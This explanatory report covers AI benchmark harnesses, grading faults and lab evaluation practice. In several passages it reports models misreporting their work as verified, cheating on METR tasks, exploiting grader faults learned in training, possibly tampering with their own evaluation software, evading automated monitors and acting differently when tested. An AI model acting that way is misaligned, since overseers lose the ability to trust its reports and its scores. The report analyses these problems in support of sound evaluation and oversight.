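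Reinforcement learning also produced a clear gain on MATH-500 when it started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions. So the paper's broad conclusion, that reinforcement learning brings only modest improvements, is a better fit for models already trained to reason than for untuned ones. However, Oat-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, in which the training helped with the older test more than with mathematics in general. Even with a sound harness, researchers need new problems to detect this.

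*Spurious Rewards* itself reported that its unusual rewards often failed to help two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects such conflicting results to how well a model already suits the task. If training only brings out an ability the model already had, a better prompt might do the same at far lower cost, so the starting model needs a fair test with good prompts.

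### Choices between training recipes

Before training a large model, developers have to choose a recipe, meaning the data and the training method. Trying each recipe at full size would cost too much, so they train small models and assume that the recipe that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one.

Comparing recipes by the scores of single checkpoints works only if the differences between recipes are larger than the random variation in score between checkpoints. Suppose recipe A is 1 point better than recipe B on average, and each model's score varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 1 point. If we compare one checkpoint from each, B will score higher about 24% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, this happens only about 1% of the time.

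Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested this idea at the Allen Institute for AI. They define three quantities for a benchmark:

- Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among models of similar training cost, divided by the average score.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their average.
- Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of recipes that the small and large models put in the same order.

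The team used models trained on 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs. The small models had 60 to 750 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the large ones had a billion. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, since a wide spread of scores helps little if each score is unstable.

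Changing how the harness scores the answers can improve the ratio. Small models almost never solve a hard mathematics problem, so their pass rates are close to zero and differ mostly by luck. The harness can instead measure how probable the model finds the correct answer, which improves gradually long before the model can produce that answer. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

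A lower value is better. When models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of those with a billion, the results included:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
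| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

With the usual score on Minerva MATH, a developer would have chosen about as well as by chance. The 90% figure needs some care because its definition uses the same measure for the small and large models. It shows that bits per byte in a small model predicts bits per byte in a large one, but a developer ultimately wants to know which large model will solve more problems.

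Averaging several checkpoints helped less, raising decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Using fewer questions sometimes helped too. A selection of 16 MMLU subjects had a better ratio than the full set and 2.6% higher decision accuracy. Heineman and colleagues suspect that bad questions cause some of the noise, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most errors in their answer keys were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since about 7 would be expected by chance.

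A high ratio doesn't rule out a fault that favours one recipe. If one dataset contains many solutions with boxed answers and the grader reads only boxed answers, models trained on that dataset will score higher at every checkpoint. The ratio will be high, but the developer may choose the recipe that teaches formatting over the one that teaches more mathematics.

### Which conclusions survive

Harness faults have mostly not changed the results of comparisons between models of very different ability. Liu writes that none of the errors in the audit of HAL and τ²-bench changes which generation of models is stronger, even though one of them created HAL's 13-point gap between two scaffolds. Grading every trial reversed 48 of the 351 pairings among HAL's airline runs (14%), and the banking correction in τ²-bench reversed 4 of 136 (3%). Anyone comparing two neighbours in the ranking could still have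 picked the wrong one.

METR's results show the same pattern. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with its new tasks. It lists the old and new figures side by side for seven of them, and the order is the same in both. The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 54 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old tasks and 91 times on the new ones. Both ratios show enormous progress, but they differ in size. The estimated doubling time since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131. The two sets share most of their tasks, so the agreement between them isn't fully independent confirmation. But METR had also moved from its in-house harness to Inspect, and when it ran five models on the old tasks in both harnesses, their order didn't change.

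In Opus 4.5's first CORE-Bench result, an unsuitable scaffold made it look worse than an older, much weaker agent, which shows that a large gap in a single harness can be an error. An error is much less likely when the gap appears in several harnesses with different scaffolds and graders. Separate measurements can agree closely, as developers' GPQA Diamond scores did with Epoch AI's.

Claims about training methods are less reliable than the size of the reported gains suggests. Ordinary grading errors often affect two models in similar ways and partly cancel out when the models are compared. But training can change how well a model fits the harness, so the errors before and after training differ, and the difference is counted as part of the gain. A 20-point gain over a badly measured starting model can therefore be weaker evidence than a 5-point gain in a careful comparison.

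Absolute thresholds are also fragile because they involve no second model whose errors could cancel out the first's. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A safety rule for models with a time horizon above 24 hours would therefore cover this model only if cheating counted as success, even though the transcripts are the same. The higher figure is also far outside the range that the tasks can measure, since METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

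## Why do AI labs build evaluation infrastructure in-house?

AI labs use test scores to decide how to continue training a model, often before anyone outside the company can try it. Anthropic is therefore hiring engineers to build both its tests and the platform that runs them. Job advertisements rarely give reasons, so any account of why labs do this work themselves is partly inference.

A lab can run its own tests without writing the software for them, because it can download a public harness such as Inspect or Harbor and run it on its own machines. Some of the usual reasons for in-house evaluation, such as secrecy, therefore explain why a lab runs the tests itself but not why it builds its own harness.

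### Testing during training

According to an earlier version of the same advertisement, Anthropic's tests run during production training, which can last several weeks, and guide decisions about it. The company wanted software that automatically detects when a model's performance or safety properties get worse. In the newer version, Anthropic asks for people comfortable being on call during training. One sample project is to take an unreliable test pipeline and "make it boring", with better retries and faster results.

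Labs need to find problems quickly during a training run. If training starts to damage a model on Monday and nobody notices until Friday, researchers may have to go back to Monday's checkpoint and lose the work since then. Stopping a healthy run because of a broken grader also wastes time on expensive machines.

Evaluations can also require many trials. Shi and colleagues ran eight models on 6,627 agent tasks, three times in each of two scaffolds. The roughly 300,000 trials cost more than $300,000 in computing, or about a dollar each. At that price, running each task once a day on a new checkpoint for three weeks would take about 139,000 trials and cost about $140,000. A lab may pay less to run its own models, but it still has to choose which tests to run and how often. Anthropic wanted sampling methods that balance coverage against computing costs.

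A public harness can run tests at large scale. Terminal-Bench (2025), for example, introduced Harbor partly to run thousands of containers in the cloud at once. But a public project can't easily supply the software that connects tests to a lab's own training system. That software has to pick up each new checkpoint, start the right tests and send the results to the people in charge of the run. Another job advertisement, Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Model Evaluations*, mentions improving an internal tool called "eval-syncer", as well as result storage and dashboards that allow earlier intervention when scores look worrying.

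Public harnesses also lack features that their users want. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) classifies the problems that users report in public harnesses by cause. Missing features were the most common cause in three of the four types of harness, accounting for 18% to 43% of reports. A lab with its own harness can add a feature when it needs one. But labs don't publish the problems in their private harnesses, so the study can't show whether private harnesses have fewer.

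### Tracing an odd result

An invented example shows how an engineer might trace an odd result to its cause within hours, as Anthropic's advertisement requires.

Suppose a coding test has 400 tasks. Monday's checkpoint scored 62%, and Thursday's scores 51%. Even without pairing the tasks, the difference has a standard error of only about 3.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for an 11-point drop. The engineer could proceed as follows:

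1. Rerun Monday's checkpoint in Thursday's harness. It now scores 54%. This model hasn't changed, so something else has probably lowered its score.
2. Compare the rates of infrastructure errors. They were 1.0% on Monday and 1.3% on Thursday, which is far too small a change to explain the drop.
3. Read the transcripts of tasks that Monday's checkpoint passed the first time and failed the second. In most of them the agent makes much the same repair as before, but the tests now reject it.
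4. Regrade the work saved on Monday with Thursday's grader. The score falls from 62% to 54% without any model running, so the fault is in the grading.
5. Undo the week's changes to the grading environment one at a time, regrading the same saved work after each. Restoring the old version of one software library brings the score back to 62%.
6. Regrade Thursday's work with the repaired grader. The new checkpoint scores 59%.

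The remaining gap of 3 points could be chance, so the engineer would run more trials before anyone changed the training. Regrading takes much less time than rerunning an agent, so someone in a hurry might start with step 4. Regrading works only if the harness saved the agent's files as well as the score.

If Monday's checkpoint had scored 62% again in the first step, the new checkpoint would be the most likely cause of the lower score, but the harness could still be at fault. Suppose the last three days of training taught the model to write longer replies, and the scaffold cuts off replies at a fixed length. The older checkpoint rarely reaches the limit, so its score stays the same. The engineer would have to read the new checkpoint's transcripts, notice the unfinished replies, and run it again with a higher limit.

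Engineers can also wrongly blame the harness. *Position* (2026) describes a harness for comparing agents on machine-learning research tasks. Scores kept stopping at 90.5% of the best known result because the agent's language model kept choosing the same embedding model, a component that turns text into lists of numbers. The developers had suspected the harness.

### Unreleased models, private tasks and reserved machines

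A checkpoint from the middle of training usually exists only inside the lab. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces plans for evaluators who work inside the company. Unlike today's external evaluators, they will have access like an employee's, so they can observe models during training. Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar promise in September 2026 but named no partner and set no terms of access. Until such plans are in wide use, a lab that wants to test its checkpoints has to do most of the testing itself.

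Labs also have reasons to limit what outsiders see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company has started giving a team from METR employee-like access instead of publishing everything.

Some tests are also secret. Anthropic refers to both "internal and industry benchmarks" but doesn't explain why it keeps some of them internal. One advantage is that a private test's answers stay off the web and out of training data, as long as nobody leaks the test or trains on it. SWE-bench's answers, by contrast, are on the web and may be in models' training data. However, outsiders can't check a private test's tasks or its grader.

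Reserved machines let a lab control memory and delays, which can affect results. In an Anthropic experiment, changing the memory limits moved a score by 6 points. Evaluations also compete with other work for the same machines, so the company's program manager coordinates computing for large tests with the infrastructure teams.

Labs can keep their tests, models and results private while using a public harness. Inspect and Harbor are open source, so a lab can run private tasks and unreleased models in them without sending anything outside. Confidentiality therefore doesn't explain why labs would write new software.

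### Release and safety decisions

Anthropic's program manager also helps prepare models for release. Anthropic says evaluations help it measure whether models "meet the bar" for capability, safety and competitive positioning. The manager tracks which tests are ready, which still need scores from older models, and which results are good enough for marketing materials. The same person has to make sure the published figures are presented honestly, which is an obvious conflict of interest.

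A small grading fault can change a release decision that depends on a fixed threshold. Suppose a lab adds safeguards to any model that can complete at least half of a set of dangerous tasks. A new model can complete 52%, but the grader rejects 5% of correct attempts. If the grader never accepts a wrong attempt, the model scores 0.52 × 0.95 = 49.4%, and the lab doesn't add the safeguards.

Labs also need to know what has changed since the previous release. *Inspect Evals' Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, part of the documentation for a public collection of tests, explains the collection's version numbers, such as 3-A. The number changes when old and new scores may no longer be comparable, and the letter changes when only the way of calling the test is different. After a change from 3 to 4, one remedy is to rerun the older models on version 4. This can be expensive, and it is impossible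 if a model is no longer available.

A lab with its own harness can postpone such changes until a training run or release is over. It could do much the same with a public harness by staying on an old version, but it would then miss any fixes. Control over updates is therefore a fairly modest advantage of a private harness.

### When tests become training environments

The strongest reason to build evaluation software in-house is probably that labs can also use much of it for training. Reinforcement learning needs the same parts as an evaluation, but it uses the grader's output to update the model instead of only storing it.

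According to Alex Shaw of Harbor, an environment needs an instruction, a sandbox and a verifier, also called a grader (AI Engineer, 2026). After releasing Terminal-Bench, Harbor's developers were surprised to find people using it for reinforcement learning and for producing transcripts to train on. They then designed Harbor to support both.

OpenAI combines evaluation and training work in one job. The *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* role includes creating reinforcement learning environments, measuring what the best models can do, and helping to steer the company's largest training runs. The job's team builds the data, environments, graders and training methods for OpenAI's agents. Researchers in this role have built tests that the company later published, including SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench and GDPval. At Anthropic, a program manager helps plan evaluations for reinforcement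 learning environments early in a model's development.

Sharing software in this way saves work, but a grading fault can then become a fault in the model. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a coding task. Thirty are correct, 65 are wrong and fail, and 5 are wrong but pass because they return the one value that the tests check. In an evaluation, this fault raises the score from 30% to 35%.

Now suppose the lab trains the model to imitate its passing attempts. If c is the share of attempts that are correct and e is the share that exploit the fault, the training examples contain this share of exploits:

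e / (c + e)

Exploits make up 5 of the 35 passing attempts, or 14%. A model that imitated these examples perfectly would exploit the fault 14% of the time, up from 5%, and would score 100%. On a harder task with 2 correct attempts and 5 exploits, the share would be 5 / 7, or 71%. So a small fault in the tests matters most on tasks that a model can barely solve, which are often the ones a lab most wants to train on.

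Reinforcement learning usually changes a model in smaller steps, but it has the same problem because exploits earn as much reward as correct solutions. False fails also affect training. If a grader rejects correct solutions that take an unusual form, the model is discouraged from writing them.

If a lab tests a model with the same grader it used in training, exploits the model learned there also raise its test score, and the lab can't detect them from the score. Running training and evaluation on the same software is safe enough as long as the final tests use different tasks and independently written graders. Even then, a fault in the shared software, such as a sandbox that lets the model access the answers, can affect both.

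### Buying evaluation companies

Labs have also bought or hired companies that make related tools, but the companies' own statements show only a loose connection to testing new models. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications and finding their security weaknesses. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said it had a staff of 23. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that create AI "coworkers", and to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tools. The announcement doesn't mention using Promptfoo to evaluate OpenAI's own models.

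OpenAI's earlier agreement to buy Neptune is closer to the work in the job advertisements (OpenAI, 2025). Neptune's software lets researchers monitor training and compare thousands of runs. Neptune had already been developing tools with OpenAI, which planned to integrate them "deep into our training stack". The software isn't an evaluation harness, but the purchase shows that OpenAI wanted to own software it relied on during training.

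Humanloop, which helped businesses manage and evaluate AI applications, announced that it was joining Anthropic and would close its platform on September 8, 2025 (Humanloop, 2025). It described the move as an acquisition, but Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, cites reporting that Anthropic hired the founders and several staff without acquiring the company's assets or intellectual property.

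### Why some evaluators gave up their own harness

Outside evaluators face many of the same technical problems as labs, and two of them have moved from software they built themselves to Inspect. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives the arguments for and against the switch. Apollo had spent about a year developing a small in-house framework and had used it to run tens of thousands of samples. Moving to Inspect meant less control over the design and probably a longer wait for new features. Apollo also expected that converting its existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

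But Inspect was likely to gain features that would take Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents. Apollo had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other frameworks. During the three-month trial, Inspect's developers often answered difficult questions within hours and added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them, which eased Apollo's worry about losing control.

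METR had built its own platform, the open-source Vivaria, in 2023. In *METR's Vivaria*, it now recommends that new projects consider Inspect, and it is winding down work on new features for Vivaria. To find out how much the move would affect its results, METR ran five models on its original tasks in both harnesses and estimated their time horizons:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
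| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The models kept the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 28 minutes ahead of o3 in Vivaria and 86 minutes ahead in Inspect. Part of this change could be chance, because the estimates are uncertain. The confidence interval for o3 in Inspect, for example, is 39 to 150 minutes.

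GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR thinks its scaffold, including the prompts, suited these two models slightly better. METR also compared pass rates task by task and found a significant difference for only three tasks, with no systematic pattern among the tasks that differed most.

METR then ran three of the models on its new set of tasks in both harnesses. This time the results were nearly identical, at 6 and 5 minutes for GPT-4o, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 116 and 119 for o3. So a harness that one organisation built for itself can give much the same results as a widely shared one. But nobody could have known this without the comparison, and labs rarely have a public reason to run such a comparison on a harness that only they use.

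Private software can also contain faults that outsiders cannot find. In the harness that *Position* describes, one part was written in Python and another in Go. The two parts handled results differently, and a default value hid the real verdict, so the harness recorded every script failure as a success. Its developers found and disclosed the fault themselves. Liu, by contrast, was able to find the errors in HAL because its code and transcripts were public.

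The balance may be different for a large lab than for Apollo or METR. A lab can afford more engineers and, unlike an outside evaluator, has a training system to connect to its tests. Switching also saves it less if it still has to maintain that connection.

### The risk of one harness for everyone

If most labs used the same harness, their scores would be easier to compare, but the labs would also share its defaults and faults. A poor time limit or prompt would affect everyone's results, and agreement between labs would look like independent confirmation.

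Harbor has already had a fault of this kind. Shi and colleagues compare each benchmark's original version with its Harbor version, using the same agent and model, and have an automated reviewer and two levels of human reviewer check the connecting software. They nevertheless found a serious fault in the connecting software for GAIA2, a benchmark in which events happen while the agent works. On all four GAIA2 tasks that reached the final human audit, Harbor's version never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for. Every trial therefore ran out of time whatever the agent did, and ten labs using that software would have agreed that their agents failed these tasks.

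Labs mix public and private parts in their evaluation infrastructure. Anthropic has run Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Harbor's Terminus-2 scaffold on machines it configured itself. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who found the CORE-Bench grading errors, is on the advisory committee for Harbor's benchmark adapters, although this doesn't show that the company has contributed to the software. Anthropic also wanted its engineers to work with outside partners on benchmarks for the whole industry.

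A lab could run a few public benchmarks in both its own harness and a shared one, as METR did when it changed platforms. A large difference in scores would reveal a fault or an unsuitable setting in one of them. But the check covers only the parts that differ between the harnesses. Harbor's adapters preserve the original benchmark's tasks and grading as closely as possible, so if the original tests reject a correct solution, both harnesses will probably mark it wrong.

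## Can a lab rely on its own measurements of its own models?

A lab can have good reasons to believe a score that nobody outside the lab can check. Its engineers can read the transcripts, inspect the grader and rerun older models, while outsiders often see only the score and a short description of the method. Whether the lab has enough evidence to trust the result is therefore a separate question from whether it has given outsiders enough to trust it.

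### Models that maintain their own tests

Labs now use their models to write and repair software, including the software that tests those models. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the system card, a report released with the model in February 2026. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the software that measures it.

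Anthropic thinks this risk was small because it believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Critics call this reasoning circular, since Opus 4.6 had helped repair some of the software behind those tests.

Suppose Anthropic starts with a 1% estimate that the model has such goals. If its tests would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 0.1%. But if a misaligned model could tamper with the tests so that they exposed it only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 0.8%, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting estimate.

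However, some of Anthropic's evidence came from software that the model could not have changed. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.6, and a model that altered Anthropic's harness wouldn't have altered theirs. But a model may recognise such a test and behave better than usual.

Anthropic's argument from its training methods is less circular, although the evidence that those methods work comes partly from tests of earlier models. The argument also assumes only that the model has no motive to tamper, so the model might still be able to. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. By September, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low"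 because of recent incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4.6 still seems reasonable, but a check that the model couldn't influence would support it better. Staff could run older models in the repaired harness and compare their scores with the original ones. This would miss tampering that affects only the new model, so people should also grade a random sample of its work.

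### Ordinary mistakes

A model can damage a harness without hidden goals. Anthropic warns that teams under time pressure may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This is risky because models sometimes misreport their work, as Anthropic later found. In June 2026, it examined 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version of Claude Mythos 5. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. Claude itself found and sorted these problems, so the counts may contain errors too.

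Two of Anthropic's examples of typical internal use involve evaluations. In one, an engineer asked Claude to translate a set of safety-test prompts into six languages. The translation worked, but Claude described its code as "verified by tonight's run" although it had changed the code after that run. The engineer had to push it to run the final version from start to finish.

The other example is a test in which models write long fiction in a user's style. Claude had built the test software over several sessions. After one prompt, it checked the software, installed a missing program and started the test on four checkpoints. After a crash, it added code to handle errors from the service that supplies the models' replies. Its only obvious mistake was shutting down its own command line, and it recovered in the next step.

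Error-handling code can easily change a score, because it determines whether failed requests count as wrong answers or drop out of the total. Both choices prevent a crash, so an engineer who checks only that the run finishes would accept either.

People make such mistakes too, and models can help find them, as AI agents did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. A lab that kept models away from its harness would lose this help. It seems better to let models work on the harness and have people review any change that affects which trials it counts or how it grades them.

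### What published corrections show

Anthropic lists corrections at the front of its system cards. One concerns BenchCAD, a test in which a model sees pictures of a machine part and writes a program that draws it. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the drawn shape overlaps the real one. Anthropic originally wrote that the benchmark's own code rejected one type of output even when the shape was right, and that it had changed the grader to accept that type. It had noticed the problem in answers from models such as GPT-5.5.

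On June 25, 2026, about two weeks after publication, Anthropic corrected this account because the published runs hadn't used the new grading. Mythos 5's score stayed at 0.384. The company expected the change to have a negligible effect and promised to use the new grading in future system cards.

The September system card allows a rough check of that prediction. It gives scores with the new grading for Claude Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. On samples of 1,000 parts, the score went from 0.379 in June to 0.376 without tools, and from 0.650 to 0.675 with tools that let the model inspect its drawings. These results are consistent with a small effect on Claude, but they aren't a clean test because Anthropic had also made other changes, such as grading the last block of code in a reply instead of the first. The effect on GPT-5.5 could be larger.

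Anthropic has made other corrections, with varying consequences:

| Subject | What was wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles | The company wrote that it had trained only on the public training puzzles, but it had also used public test puzzles | A new account of the training, and a chart of scores on puzzles the model hadn't trained on |
| Mythos 5's alignment risk | The summary called the risk "low", but the detailed section called it "very low" | "Very low" in both places |
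| Fable 5 on Vending-Bench, a simulated business | The text gave the wrong effort level for the best result | "High" instead of "max" |
| Claude Mythos Preview on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use | A faulty zoom tool and a short limit on replies had lowered the score | A new run with both problems fixed |

Anthropic's November 2025 correction about training data matters most for interpreting a score. The original chart showed results on the public test puzzles, some of which the model may have seen in training.

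Corrections like these are some evidence of honesty. The harness is private, so outsiders had almost no way to discover that the BenchCAD runs had used the old grading, and Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Anthropic also disclosed that it couldn't reproduce the scores that Surge AI, the maker of a document-reading test called GDP.pdf, had reported for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's own runs gave lower scores.

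A list of corrections can't show how many errors remain, and a lab that never checks its scores will have no corrections to list. Even honest corrections can introduce a bias if staff investigate disappointing scores more carefully than pleasing ones. Suppose 20 scores each contain a 3-point error, with 10 too high and 10 too low, so the average is right. If staff correct 8 of the low scores but only 3 of the high ones, 7 scores are still too high and 2 too low, which makes the average 0.75 points too high. Anthropic's BrowseComp revisions, which lowered its scores, show that it does sometimes look for errors in its favour.

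### When another model answers the question

Outsiders testing Fable 5 couldn't get its answer to every question, because Anthropic screens prompts with classifiers, programs that flag risky topics such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Developers who called Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had chosen to send such prompts to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was available only to selected partners.

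According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the independent tester Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. It included those answers in Fable 5's score. If Opus 4.8 scored 10 points lower on these tasks than Fable 5 would have, the overall score would be 0.8 points lower than if Fable 5 had answered every task itself. If Fable 5 could have solved 60% of these tasks and the testers had counted them all as failures, the overall score would be 4.8 points lower.

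Vals AI published Fable 5's scores both with Opus 4.8's answers included and with refusals counted as failures. The overall index hardly changed, going from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on the science test GPQA Diamond, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The difference is about 74 of the 198 questions, so Opus 4.8 must have supplied more than a third of the correct answers behind the higher score.

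Both scores usefully describe what a customer gets, the higher one with the fallback switched on and the lower one without it. Neither measures how well Fable 5 itself can answer science questions. Readers need results from Mythos 5 to judge that, and only Anthropic and its chosen partners could test that model.

Testers could also miss the substitution. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log rather than in the answer, so a harness that saved only the answers would have attributed them all to Fable 5. ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private puzzles.

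Anthropic has to make similar choices in its own tests. In one programming test of Fable 5.1, another model completed at least one step in 72% of the trials but under 1% of all steps. Either figure alone would be a misleading measure of how much the other model contributed. Anthropic advises using the scores from this test only to compare the ways of organising agents that it tested. On OSWorld 2.0, by contrast, it gave Fable 5.1 a zero for any task in which the safeguards intervened.

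### What METR learned inside Anthropic

No public test can show how quickly a lab's unreleased models are improving or how much its AI speeds up research. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to estimate both. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

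The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

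A figure that is too low in the middle of a trend can make progress seem to accelerate. Suppose a lab's true index rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 150 in the next. If a harness fault lowers the middle figure to 137, the index seems to rise by 7 points and then by 13, or 1.9 times as fast, although the true rate never changed. Anthropic builds its index from its internal benchmark results, so access to those results isn't enough to rule out such a fault. Someone would have to rerun the older models or inspect the harness.

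Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can check much less than METR could. According to the report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other AI developers.

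This may be a good reason for secrecy, but it means readers have to rely on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Some readers draw bold conclusions anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, possibly less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong.

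Access to private documents revealed Anthropic's own estimate of how much AI had sped up its research, which no outside test could have done. In August, Anthropic told the public that the research had become significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure, but also with 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

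METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Automated tests could rule out a dangerous ability to do AI research only in models that scored below certain limits. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey. None of the 16 people surveyed thought the model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job. Even if they had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with up to 17% of staff thinking that it could. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions.

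METR wasn't paid for the November assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR depends on labs for access, and a reviewer who fears losing access may soften its criticism. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that this hasn't happened. A lab that wanted to mislead a reviewer would still have an advantage, because it controls most of what the reviewer sees.

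### Comparing the outside checks

Outsiders can rerun a test, audit its transcripts or examine a lab's internal data, and each method can find different problems:

| Possible problem | Rerunning the test | Auditing transcripts | Examining internal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's prompts or tools make its model look unusually good or bad | Yes, with different prompts or tools | Sometimes | Sometimes |
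| The grader rejects correct answers | Only with a different grader | Yes | Yes, if the data include transcripts |
| Another model answered some questions | Only if the service reveals it | Only if the transcripts record it | Yes, if the lab recorded it |
| The lab left out unfavourable runs | Rarely | No, if it publishes only the favourable ones | Yes, if it shares every run |
| A score comes from an unreleased model or private tasks | No | Only if the lab shares the transcripts | Yes |

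Rerunning a test is most informative when the new harness differs from the lab's. On OfficeQA Pro, a set of 133 questions about US Treasury documents, Anthropic supplied the documents as text, and Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 scored almost the same, at 67.1% and 66.2%. Databricks, which created the benchmark, supplied them as images and measured 57.9% for Fable 5 and 48.1% for Opus 4.8. Some of that 10-point gap could be chance, but the newer model may well be better at reading images of documents. Neither Anthropic's test nor the transcripts from either harness alone could have shown this. Transcripts were more useful in the audit of HAL, because rerunning HAL's code would have repeated its errors.

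Timing limits all three methods. The public can rerun a test only after a model's release, when the lab has already made its decision. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, almost as long as the 12 weeks between the system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Anthropic's compliance framework for California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes testing by outside evaluators. They test versions of a model with and without its training to avoid harm, and their results contribute to the decision to launch. Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself.
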